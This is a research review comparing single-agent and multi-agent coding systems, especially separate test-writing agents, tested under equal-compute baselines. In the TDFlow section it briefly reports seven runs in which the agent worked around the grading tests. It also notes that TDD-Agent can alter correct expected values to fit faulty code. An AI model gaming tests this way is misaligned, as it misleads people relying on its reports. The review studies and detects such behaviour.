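Chen and colleagues tested whether the amount of testing affects how many issues coding agents resolve. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, and an agent system that lets each model decide whether to write tests. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of issues and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. Since models differ in many other ways, Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions and compared each model's results before and after. They told two models to write at least one new test file that would run, and two others to write none.

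| Model | Instruction | Issues where test writing changed as intended | Resolved before → after (of 500) | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 |

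None of the changes in the number of resolved issues was statistically significant. The number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) changed much more. GPT-5.2 produced 19.8% more output tokens when it had to write tests. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking read 49.0% fewer input tokens and DeepSeek 32.9% fewer.

The experiment does not prove that self-written tests are useless. Both models that stopped writing test files resolved slightly fewer issues, and the interval for Kimi K2 Thinking includes a loss of up to 32 issues. Agents in every condition could still run the projects' existing tests or try out code from the command line. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and took the standard-instruction runs from a public leaderboard, in some cases with a different version of the agent system. With the new instructions, GPT-5.2 resolved 27 issues that it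 had failed before and failed 27 that it had resolved. This suggests considerable random variation, which could hide a small effect.

The result still gives little reason to expect much from adding tests alone. The extra instruction asked for a test file but did not say where its expected values should come from, so the model that wrote the code also supplied those values. Having a second agent write more tests of the same kind would use more compute, and there is not much reason to expect more correct programs as a result.

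## What the papers that introduced separate test agents measured

*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2023) compared having GPT-3.5-turbo write code and tests in one conversation with having separate agents write them. With separate agents, the share of correct tests rose from 61.0% to 87.8% on one benchmark and from 51.8% to 89.9% on another, and more of the finished programs were correct. However, hiding the code from the test author was only one of several differences between the two setups. Older systems had already split the work in other ways.

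### Programs and tests that vote on each other

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separated test writing from code writing without using agents. A model first writes 100 programs from the task description. In separate requests, it receives the same description with an empty function and an instruction to write assertions, so it doesn't see the programs when it writes the tests. The model gets 100 of these requests, and up to five assertions are kept from each, for a maximum of 500 tests per task. The researchers removed the worked examples from the descriptions because the model could have copied them into its tests.

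CodeT then runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass, and CodeT returns a program from the group with the highest score. (The main experiments used the square root of the number of programs, which gives the tests more weight.)

Suppose the model writes ten programs and ten tests for the median task. Six tests use lists of odd length, and every program passes them. The other four use lists of even length. Two of these expect the mean of the two middle values, and two expect the lower one. If six programs return the mean and four return the lower value, every program passes eight tests, so the first group scores 6 × 8 = 48 and the second scores 4 × 8 = 32. If six programs returned the lower value and four returned the mean, CodeT would return a wrong program.

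On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, CodeT raised the share solved by code-davinci-002, OpenAI's strongest code model in the study, from 47.0% to 65.8%. On MBPP, a set of 427 short Python tasks, the share rose from 58.1% to 67.7%, and on difficult contest problems it rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. The baseline was a single program per task, so CodeT also used far more computation.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried ranking the groups by only one of the two counts. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval tasks solved.

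| Model | Single program | Ranked by number of programs | Ranked by number of tests passed | Ranked by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5 | 41.2 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0 | 44.4 | 35.0 | 50.2 |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0 | 55.9 | 58.4 | 65.8 |

For the two weaker models, selecting among sampled programs by tests alone gave worse results than writing a single program and not testing it. The researchers call a test toxic if the reference solution fails it but at least one sampled program passes. A wrong test that no sampled program passes is harmless because it adds to no group's score.

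CodeT relies on incorrect programs failing in different ways, so that they split into small groups. If most of the sampled programs share an error, CodeT can rank their group first. For 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, code-cushman-001 wrote a correct program that CodeT did not rank first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute about a fifth of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the task.

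One such task asked for the smallest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Sixteen wrong programs passed 102 of the model's tests, while seven correct ones passed 96, so the tests favoured the misreading too. In trials by Valentin and colleagues, repeated samples from GPT-4o often shared an error, which suggests that newer models have the same problem.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also gave weaker models the tests that code-davinci-002 had written. This raised code-cushman-001's score on HumanEval from 44.5% to 47.1%. CodeGen, a model from a different developer, gained more, rising from 36.7% to 47.7%. However, CodeGen's own tests were much worse, so the comparison cannot distinguish the benefit of using another model's tests from the benefit of using better tests.

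CodeT is still in use. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses CodeT's agreement rule to discard tests that look invalid. That filter could keep a wrong test if enough programs make the same mistake.

### Testers who see the coder's work

The role-based systems of 2023 were modelled on software companies. *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 the roles of analyst, coder and tester. The analyst breaks the task into steps, the coder writes the program, and the tester reads it and reports problems, for up to four exchanges. The tester simulates the tests in text without running anything. All three agents exchange their work through a shared record, so the system separates their roles but not their contexts.

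Given only the task description, the coder alone solved 45.1% of HumanEval tasks. Adding the tester raised this to 56.8%, and adding the analyst too raised it to 63.5%. A tester that reads the code can therefore be useful. In one example, it noticed that the line `lst = list(set(lst))` would remove duplicates that should have been kept. Running the worked examples from the task as well barely changed the result (64.6%). The tester sometimes did harm by asking for a program to raise an error when the task required it to return a value.

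Dong and colleagues also tested the effect of role-playing by removing the assigned roles while keeping the instructions for analysis, coding and testing. The share of tasks solved fell from 64.4% to 60.0%, or seven tasks out of 160. In another control, the same model revised its own code up to ten times. It solved 55.5% of tasks, slightly fewer than the 57.3% it solved in one attempt, while the team solved 74.4% under the same conditions. This suggests that the extra rounds alone did not produce the gain, although the comparison did not fully equalize compute.

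*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes five roles, including an Engineer who writes the code and a QA Engineer who then writes test cases. Before the QA Engineer starts, the Engineer writes and runs its own unit tests and repairs the program, with up to three retries. Hong and colleagues credit the feedback from these self-written tests with a gain of 5.4 percentage points on MBPP. MetaGPT's scores of 85.9% on HumanEval and 87.7% on MBPP cannot show what a separate tester adds.

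ChatDev follows a similar plan, with agents conversing in pairs. *ChatDev* (2023) divides testing into reviewing the code and running the software. According to *Think-on-Process* (2024), ChatDev's testers compile the finished software and assess the result, and *Shadows in the Code* (2025) notes that the Programmer takes part in both the coding and testing phases. Separate phases and job titles don't ensure that any agent works out the expected results independently. A later system, described in *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025), comes closer to this because its Tester derives the test cases directly from the user's requirement.

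### How AgentCoder works

AgentCoder uses two language-model agents and one ordinary script:

1. The programmer receives an unfinished function with its name, description and a few worked examples. It restates the problem, chooses a method, drafts it in pseudocode and writes the program.
2. The test designer receives the same unfinished function but not the programmer's code. Its instructions ask for basic cases, edge cases and large inputs.
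3. The test executor, a Python script, runs the program on the tests. If they all pass, it returns the program to the user.
4. If any test fails, the executor sends the error message to the programmer, which writes a new version for the executor to run. The loop stops when every test passes or the budget, five rounds in the experiments, runs out.

Both agents use the same model, and only the program changes during the loop. The programmer agent cannot dispute a wrong test, so a correct program may go back for repair until the rounds run out.

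In the paper's own demonstration, the programmer and the test designer misread the task in the same way. The task, from HumanEval, asks whether any two numbers in a list are "closer to each other than given threshold". The programmer's code also accepts pairs whose distance equals the threshold. The test designer, which had not seen that code, expects `True` for the list [1.0, 2.5, 3.5, 5.0] and a threshold of 1.0, although the closest pair is exactly 1.0 apart. It also expects `True` for three identical numbers and a threshold of 0. Read literally, the task requires `False` in both cases, but the program passes both tests. A program that followed the wording would have failed them and been sent back for repair.

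### One agent compared with two

For the comparison, one agent wrote the code and then the tests in the same conversation. The results for separate agents match the paper's other figures for GPT-3.5-turbo. A test counts as correct if the benchmark's reference solution passes it, and coverage is the share of the reference solution's lines that the tests run. HumanEval-ET and MBPP-ET contain the same tasks as HumanEval and MBPP, with more than 100 extra hidden tests each. The table also includes CodeCoT, an earlier method in which one agent writes both code and tests. All figures are percentages.

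| Measure | Benchmark | One agent | CodeCoT | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | HumanEval | 61.0 | 67.1 | 87.8 |
| Correct tests | MBPP | 51.8 | 79.0 | 89.9 |
| Coverage | HumanEval | 72.5 | 77.2 | 87.5 |
| Coverage | MBPP | 75.9 | 82.9 | 89.5 |
| Tasks solved | HumanEval | 71.3 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| Tasks solved | HumanEval-ET | 61.6 | 69.5 | 77.4 |
| Tasks solved | MBPP | 79.4 | 89.5 | 89.9 |
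| Tasks solved | MBPP-ET | 59.1 | 63.0 | 89.1 |

Separate agents solved 14 more of the 164 HumanEval tasks than the single agent. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 18 percentage points for the difference, so chance could explain it. The gain on MBPP is clearer.

CodeCoT's solve rate was almost as high as AgentCoder's on the two original benchmarks, and 8 to 10 points higher than that of the paper's own single agent. How a single agent is instructed can therefore matter as much as adding a second agent. Huang and colleagues took CodeCoT's solve rates from the CodeCoT paper, which makes the comparison less exact. AgentCoder led CodeCoT by 8 and 26 points on the two stricter benchmarks, which fits the idea that its test designer was better at finding edge cases.

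With GPT-4, AgentCoder solved 96.3% of HumanEval tasks and 91.8% of MBPP tasks, and about 90% of its tests were correct. Huang and colleagues report no single-agent result for GPT-4. The 96.3% score on HumanEval also leaves little room to measure an improvement from any design change.

### What changed along with the second agent

The test designer worked without seeing the programmer's code, but it differed from the single agent in other ways too. It worked from the description, in a separate conversation, while the single agent wrote its tests after its code. It also had detailed instructions about which cases to cover. Huang and colleagues print those instructions but none for the single agent, and they credit the instructions for AgentCoder's tests being more accurate than those of earlier methods.

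The separate agents also made at least one additional call to the model. Huang and colleagues report that AgentCoder used fewer tokens than other multi-agent systems (56.9K against MetaGPT's 138.2K on HumanEval, for example), but they don't report how many the single agent used. It is therefore unclear whether a single agent with the same compute would have done as well.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the result, both of which would make a single agent's tests worse. Writing code and tests together may distract the agent, or the code may bias the tests, so that they miss the same edge cases as the program. The researchers tried neither of two experiments that could have separated these effects. Giving the code to a fresh test author would have removed the distraction but kept the bias. Having one agent write its tests before its code would have prevented the bias but kept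 the two jobs together.

Comparing the accuracy of tests written for correct and incorrect programs would also have helped, because copied mistakes should appear mainly where the program is wrong. Huang and colleagues report only averages. On the two stricter benchmarks, the single agent solved 61.6% and 59.1% of tasks, and 61.0% and 51.8% of its tests were correct, respectively. These rates could be similar because the tests copied the code's mistakes, or because a weak model often works out the expected answer incorrectly.

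The paper's example of bias is not convincing either. For the task about close numbers, CodeCoT's program subtracts one number from another without taking the absolute value. Huang and colleagues argue that its tests miss this error because they use only ascending lists. But on an ascending list the difference is negative, so the program as printed wrongly reports a close pair. Running CodeCoT's own first test, which expects `False` for [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] and a threshold of 0.5, would have exposed the error.

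A second experiment removed parts of AgentCoder instead of merging them. The programmer alone solved 61.0% of HumanEval tasks. It solved 64.0% when it could read the test designer's tests without running them, and 64.6% when only the examples in the task description were run. The complete system solved 74.4% after the first round and 79.9% by the end. The test designer's tests helped much more when the system ran them, but this does not show that the test author and the programmer need to be different agents.

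Neither accuracy nor coverage measures how often tests reject wrong code. The assertion `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` counts as correct and runs every line of the short median program, but a program that returns the lower middle value of an even-length list also passes it.

At 87.8% accuracy per test, a suite of eight tests would be entirely correct only 35% of the time if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster on hard tasks, so the real share may be higher. Wrong tests have remained a problem on larger tasks even for the much stronger models that Cuadron and Gupta tried.

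### Human-written tests and generated tests

Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, measured how much worse a repair system performs with generated tests than with human-written ones. TDFlow repairs real software using several agents. If no tests exist, one agent reads the issue and writes tests that should fail until the fault is fixed. A second agent reads the project and proposes a change, and a third corrects the format if the change does not apply cleanly. Other agents each investigate one failing test with a debugger and report the cause. The second agent then uses the reports to propose a new change, for up to ten rounds. TDFlow locks the tests and blocks changes to the test folders.

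On SWE-bench Verified, Han and colleagues used GPT-5 for all the repair work and changed only the source of the tests:

| Tests | Issues resolved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 94.3% | $1.01 |
| Written by Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.0% | $4.12 |

The paper's introduction gives 69.8% instead of 68.0% for generated tests. The benchmark normally hides the human-written tests and uses them for grading. TDFlow could read them, so its 94.3% measures how often it can satisfy tests it has seen and is not comparable to ordinary scores on the benchmark. The human-written tests may also contain details that the issue does not mention. Han and colleagues could not run 45 of the 500 issues.

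Showing an agent the grading tests makes it easier for the agent to cheat, so three engineers inspected all 800 runs that used human-written tests, including 300 on a second benchmark. They found seven cases in which TDFlow had worked around the tests, and Han and colleagues counted these as failures.

Han and colleagues call a test successful if it fails before the developers' fix and passes after it. TDFlow resolved 93.3% of the issues for which every generated test was successful. They conclude that it does not matter whether a person or a model writes the tests if the tests capture the fault correctly. This conclusion is probably too strong, because the 93.3% covers only issues with successful tests, and issues that are easy to describe in a test may also be easy to fix.

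The 26-point drop occurred even though TDFlow's test author and implementer came from different providers. The experiment cannot show whether using different models helped, because Han and colleagues did not try GPT-5 with tests it had written itself. They attribute much of the weak result to the locked tests, since TDFlow cannot correct a test that is wrong from the start. When no proposed change passes every test, TDFlow limits the damage by choosing the one that passes the most new tests without breaking old ones.

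*TDD-Agent* (2026) handles wrong tests by dropping both role separation and test locking. One agent writes the tests, then the code, and may revise either after a failed run. This lets it correct a wrong expected value, but also lets it change a correct one to match faulty code, such as changing 2.5 to 2 when its median program wrongly returns 2.

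## Whether the gains survive when a single agent gets the same compute

A team of agents usually makes more model calls than the single agent it is compared with. Models also tend to score higher when they get several attempts at a task or more room to reason, so a team can outscore a single agent even if dividing the work doesn't help. AgentCoder's results left this possibility open, and a single-agent baseline with equal compute can test it.

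### Counting the tokens

Suppose a task description, a program and a set of tests are each 500 tokens long. The implementer uses 1,000 tokens to read the description and write a program, and a separate test author uses another 1,000 to read the description and write tests. After a failed run, the implementer reads the description, its program and a 200-token error message, then writes a new program. Each repair uses 1,700 tokens.

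| Repairs | Tokens the team uses | Programs a single agent could write with those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3,700 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 7,100 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 10.5 |

With the budget for three repairs, a single agent could write one set of tests and six programs, run every program on the tests and submit the one that passes the most. Or it could skip the tests, write seven programs and return the most common output. If each program independently gave the right output 60% of the time, the vote would be right about 71% of the time, even if all the wrong programs agreed with one another. This 11-point gain needs no second role, but the real gain would be smaller because programs from one model often share errors, as GPT-4o's repeated samples did.

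How many programs an agent system could write with the compute for three repairs depends on whether the researchers count tokens, money or time. Providers usually charge more for tokens that a model writes than for tokens it reads, and the model reads a lot during repairs. If written tokens cost five times as much, the money for three repairs would buy 5.7 programs instead of 7.1. Time also matters because the system can write seven programs at once but has to finish one repair before it starts the next.

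Agents that read one another's answers use more tokens still. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent answers cost as much as a debate in which K agents answer in each of T rounds and read the others' previous answers:

number of answers = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)w

Here w is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If w is 0.5, five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 calls but use as many tokens as 35 independent answers.

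PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) sets different standards for claiming a gain and for ruling one out. A team's gain over a single agent counts only if that agent used at least as much compute. A single agent rules out a gain if it does equally well with no more compute than the team.

### Nine studies against a stronger baseline

This concern predates PACE. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues called for cost-controlled evaluations of agents in *AI Agents That Matter* (2025), and Wang, Wang and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (2024) that one agent with a strong prompt almost matched the best group discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted 516 results for multi-agent systems, most of them on reasoning and general knowledge, from the tables of nine studies.

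Five of the studies compared the same multi-agent systems with both a single attempt by one agent and several attempts combined, usually by a vote. The multi-agent system beat the single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these its advantage disappeared against the combined attempts. Of those 53 wins over a single attempt, 38 were small enough to be noise under the audit's main assumptions.

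In one of the audited studies, by Choi, Zhu and Li, agents that debated did better than a single attempt but worse than a vote without debate. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate used more compute and lowered accuracy by about three points.

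| Single-agent baseline | Comparisons | Mean difference, team minus single agent (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 358 | −3.2 |
| Several attempts combined | 360 | −5.1 |
| Equal budget or shared limit | 114 | −1.2 |
| The last two together | 474 | −4.2 |

On average, the teams did worse than even a single attempt. They lost by an average of only 1.2 points to baselines with an equal budget, so the combined figure of −4.2 comes mostly from baselines that took several attempts, where no one checked that the costs matched. By the PACE standards, a single agent with no more compute did at least as well as the team in 356 of the 516 results. In 51, the team beat a baseline that used at least as much of the resource the study had matched. The other 109 were inconclusive.

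These averages don't describe multi-agent systems in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the 516 results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that a new study could plausibly find an average gain. Results also vary with who runs the comparison. The paper introducing the MAS-Orchestra system reported a lead of 8.9 points over sampled baselines, but a later study that shared some of its authors found a deficit of 2.4 points on different models and benchmarks.

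Only 75 of the 516 results, or 15%, come from programming benchmarks. Teams came out ahead in about 18 of the 75:

| Benchmark | Results | Team ahead | Mean difference (percentage points) | Single-agent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 20 | 8 | −4.8 | One attempt |
| MBPP | 20 | 3 | −8.2 | One attempt |
| SWE-bench Lite | 17 | 2 | −6.4 | One attempt |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9 | 3 | −1.7 | Same limit on iterations |
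| Terminal-Bench | 9 | 2 | −6.7 | Same limit on iterations |

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the teams solved 24.6% of issues on average, while a single agent solved 31.0% with one attempt and 35.7% with five. The teams' median cost was 7.6 times that of one attempt and 0.9 times that of five. The single-agent scores are the best across several entries, which favours the single agent.

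The pattern therefore holds for programming too, but the audit provides little evidence about having a separate agent write the tests. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sorts the systems into debates, ensembles, teams with a central coordinator, workflows designed by automatic search, and a single agent that revises its own answer. None of these categories depends on who writes the tests.

### What agents with the same information can tell each other

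Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves a limit on what agents can gain by talking. Let Y be the right answer, S the material that every agent reads, X₁ to X_K the material that only one agent reads, and H the record of everything the agents tell one another. I(Y; X | S) measures how much X reveals about Y to somebody who already knows S. The proposition is:

if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0

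An agent's message can depend only on what the agent has read, earlier messages and random choices unrelated to the answer. So if the agents' private material reveals nothing new about the answer, their conversation can't either. Suppose an implementer and a test author have both read only "Write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers." However long they discuss it, they cannot find out whether the person who asked wants 2 or 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4.

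The proof applies to an ideal reader who extracts everything from the material. Real models overlook things in their instructions, and a second look may help, whether through a conversation with another agent or another attempt by the same agent. The proposition doesn't show which works better with the same compute, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared them in an experiment.

Five copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, debated 250 multiple-choice questions for three rounds and answered 56.7% correctly, using almost 20,000 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers from the same model scored 58.1% and used about 14,000 tokens per question. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate, so the experiment does not rule out a small gain from debate.

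The debate also made the agents' errors more alike. All five finished with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. In the earlier probability model, this corresponds to a higher r, the chance that a test author repeats the implementer's mistake. This is a reason to keep the test author out of the implementer's conversation, although the evidence is indirect because it comes from a small model answering exam questions, not from coding agents.

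A second experiment gave the agents different information. All five agents saw the same four clues, which pointed to a wrong answer. Each also saw two of six other clues, which pointed to the right one. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, while a vote among 30 agents that saw the same partial sets of clues but did not talk was right 1.0% of the time with nearly the same compute. But guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time, and a single agent that saw all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. If a user tells only the implementer about a requirement, adding it to the task description for both agents is likely to work much better than relying on the agents to pass it on.

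Agents that use different models could make different errors even when they read the same material. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), one of the audited studies, Zhang, Cui and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini with a Llama model in four debate systems. Three of the mixed systems beat the better of their two single-model versions by 0.3 to 2.4 points, and the fourth fell 1.7 points short. The results table does not include cost. In an exploratory run, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined a Llama and a Qwen model, which made their errors less correlated but raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points.

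### A critic that never changed a decision

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of three. In the team, a planner set sub-goals, an executor chose each action, and a critic offered a one-line correction when the executor got stuck. All three ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model. An automatic search repeatedly rewrote the agents' prompts and kept improvements, with the same total number of model calls for the team as for the single agent.

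On ALFWorld, where an agent carries out tasks in a simulated environment described in text, the team completed 76.9% of 134 tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. The team succeeded on nine tasks that the single agent failed, and failed on seven that the single agent completed (p = 0.80). On WebShop, a web-shopping benchmark, the team scored 0.185 on average and the single agent 0.245, a difference that could also be due to chance (p = 0.12).

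The budgets were equal only during the search. When Dylan and colleagues measured the results on ALFWorld, the team made 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0, yet the team did no better than tie. They also ran a version in which the team got two to three times as much compute during the search, and both sides completed 73.9% of tasks. The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, so both worked from default instructions. Across the test tasks, the critic intervened 163 times and never changed the executor's decision.

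Neither benchmark involves programming, and the critic had no independent way to check the executor's work. A test author is in a different position because it writes its opinion as a program that can be run.

### What changes when an agent runs a test

The proposition about conversation assumes that the agents get no outside feedback, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts compilers and unit tests as such feedback. Running a test can therefore reveal a slip that conversation alone might miss. It does less to expose a misreading of the task, because the expected value still comes from an agent that read the same description. But tests from the project's developers can contain facts about the intended behaviour that neither agent had.

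Tests can also determine whether revising programs is worthwhile. Suppose 800 of 1,000 programs are correct, and an agent that revises them all fixes 30% of the wrong ones and breaks 10% of the correct ones. It fixes 60 and breaks 80, leaving 780 correct. Now suppose the system accepts only revisions that pass the tests, which let through 90% of the useful revisions and 20% of the harmful ones. The agent then fixes 54 programs and breaks 16, leaving 838 correct. Under the formula in *PACE*, the revisions help as long as the tests let through fewer than 67.5% of the harmful ones. Tests that share the implementer's misreading let through more harmful revisions.

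A single agent can run tests too, and if only the team is allowed to, a benefit of running the code will look like a benefit of dividing the work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore requires researchers to give both sides the same tools, and traces one of the largest apparent gains in the audited studies, 96.51% against 57.0%, to a comparison with unequal tools. In AgentCoder, the test designer's tests also helped far more once the system ran them.

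*PACE* also allows the single agent several sessions, as long as no session reads another's output and a fixed procedure, not a model, combines the results. CodeT would qualify even though it separates test writing from code writing, because it writes programs in some sessions, writes tests in others and picks a program by running the tests. Under these rules, a system becomes a team only when one session's output goes into another, for example when the implementer receives a failing test and repairs its code. A single agent can therefore use its compute to write tests in a fresh session as well as to write more programs.

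### A software team against one agent with equal compute

*CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a programming team that includes a tester with a baseline given equal compute. The team builds a whole Python project from written requirements. Four architect agents propose designs, and another agent chooses one and turns it into a contract that lists every file, its purpose and its public functions. Developer agents then write the files. A quality-assurance agent writes temporary tests from the requirements and the contract, runs them and sends any failures to the developer responsible, for up to three rounds. All the agents run on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B.

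The quality-assurance agent has a separate role, but its information is only partly separate because it works from a contract that the team's architects and selector wrote. If the contract says that `median` returns the lower middle value, the developers and the quality-assurance agent will probably both follow it.

Each system attempted each of 104 projects five times. The score is the average share of the original project's tests that the finished code passed. The agents could not see these tests. Compute is measured in node-hours, where one node-hour is one machine used for an hour.

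| System | Median node-hours per attempt | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, one call | 0.8 | 33.34% |
| Single agent in a loop (AutoGPT) | 10.5 | 38.92% |
| CodeS | 7.0 | 43.25% |
| Single agent, compute matched to the team | 29.8 | 45.80% |
| CodeS, compute matched to the team | 29.8 | 46.06% |
| CodeTeam | 30.0 | 48.25% |

CodeS is an earlier method that sketches a project in layers and then fills in the code. No system passed all of a project's tests in any of its 520 attempts, so the scores measure partial success.

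CodeTeam beat a single agent that made one call by almost 15 points and one that worked in a loop by more than 9, but it beat a single agent with equal compute by only 2.45. Extra compute therefore accounts for roughly three quarters or more of the original lead, depending on which single agent is the baseline. Wang and colleagues do not explain how the equal-compute agent used its extra compute, and using it better might have narrowed the gap further.

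They also did not test whether the remaining 2.45 points could be due to chance. Their comparisons of CodeTeam with other systems on the same 104 projects have 95% intervals of about ±2.7 points. If the equal-compute comparison is about as noisy, its interval would run from roughly −0.3 to 5.2 points, which includes both a useful gain and no gain.

Wang and colleagues tested CodeTeam without the quality-assurance agent's tests and the repairs that followed them. On a subset of 24 projects, the share of hidden tests passed fell by 7.17 points (95% interval 4.26 to 10.08) from 55.0%, the largest drop from any change they measured by running code. This drop is larger than the team's lead over the single agent with equal compute, so a single agent may be able to recover most of the benefit of testing and repair by itself. The comparison is rough because the full system in this experiment also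 consulted examples of other projects' designs, which the system in the table did not.

This experiment removed the test author, the test runs and the repairs together. Wang and colleagues do not report giving the saved compute to the remaining agents, and they did not try letting the developers write and run their own tests. The 7.17 points therefore show that testing and repair mattered to this system, but not that a separate agent had to write the tests.

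The quality-assurance agent's verdicts were somewhat informative. The 282 finished projects it accepted passed 55.2% of the hidden tests on average, compared with 40.0% for the 238 it rejected. Some of this difference may arise because simpler projects are easier both to build and to approve. Every accepted project still failed at least one hidden test.

### What remains for a separate test author

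CodeTeam's 2.45-point gain is the most direct estimate in these studies of what dividing the work adds to a coding system beyond the effect of extra compute. The gain comes from the whole team, including its four architects and its contract, so the test author's share could be smaller, or larger if other parts of the team wasted compute. The cases elsewhere in the audit where teams did worse mostly involve agents debating a question, which is a poor model for an agent that writes tests without reading the implementer's work.

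None of the three studies isolates the effect of a separate test author at equal compute. AgentCoder's comparison came closer but did not match the compute. A comparison that did both would give each side the same model, compute budget and permission to run code, and would change only whether the implementer or a fresh session writes the tests. Until researchers run it, a higher score for a system with a separate test author is weak evidence that the separation itself helps, especially when the single agent got only one attempt.

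## Experiments on what the test author has seen

Researchers can study separation more cleanly by keeping the model and the faulty program the same and changing only what the test author reads before writing tests. Two studies did this with short Python functions, and a 2026 benchmark measured how well agents write tests for real projects when they cannot see the code. These experiments measure the quality of the tests but do not pass them to an implementer for repairs, so they cannot show how many more programs would end up correct.

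### How the implementer's reading reaches the test author

Suppose the implementer has decided that the median of an even-length list is the lower middle value. A separate test author can pick up that decision from any of these sources:

| Source | What the test author might find there |
|---|---|
| The code | The expression `xs[(len(xs) - 1) // 2]`, from which it works out that [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 2 |
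| The conversation | The implementer's remark that it will take the lower middle value |
| A plan or summary from a coordinating agent | A request to check that even-length lists return the lower middle value |
| Comments | A line above the function stating that the result is always an element of the list |
| Version history | A commit message, "Fix median for even lists", which makes 2 look like a settled answer |
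| Shared memory files | A note for later sessions that medians in this project always come from the list |

Several teams described earlier left at least one of these routes open. Dong and colleagues' tester read the coder's program from a shared record, and CodeTeam's quality-assurance agent worked from a contract that other agents had written. Starting the test author in a fresh session only keeps it from seeing the implementer's conversation. An agent working in the same folder as the implementer can still open the code, read the commit messages and load the notes.

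Asking an agent not to look at files is weaker than removing them. In spot checks for *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) saw their agent tie its tests closely to the code even when it also had the specification. They then told it to write down the expected behaviour before opening the code, which works only if the agent complies. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the relevant code with placeholders. They also searched the agents' logs for access to files derived from the developers' tests, and reran the affected cases in a more restricted environment.

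### Tests written after faulty code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied models that write tests for a program that is already wrong. It used two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tasks came from HumanEval+ (HumanEval with many more hidden tests), the full MBPP set of 974 tasks, and BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks use 139 Python libraries.

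To collect faulty programs, the researchers had each model write ten programs per task from the description. They kept programs that ran to the end but gave a wrong output on at least one of the benchmark's tests. They dropped programs that failed more than half of the tests, because such faults are easy to expose. From the rest, they kept the one program per task that failed the fewest tests. The faults in the experiment are therefore harder to find than typical ones.

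The models then wrote tests for these programs. They could repair tests that did not compile but got no other feedback. A suite detected a fault if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution. Models detected about 25% of the faults when they wrote tests in a fresh session from the task description alone, and about 14% when they wrote them after the faulty code.

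The table shows how many percentage points each model's detection rate fell in five set-ups that exposed it to the faulty code, compared with giving it only the description.

| Model | Description and code | Code, summarised first | Code, step-by-step reasoning | Code, self-check | Conversation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
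| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
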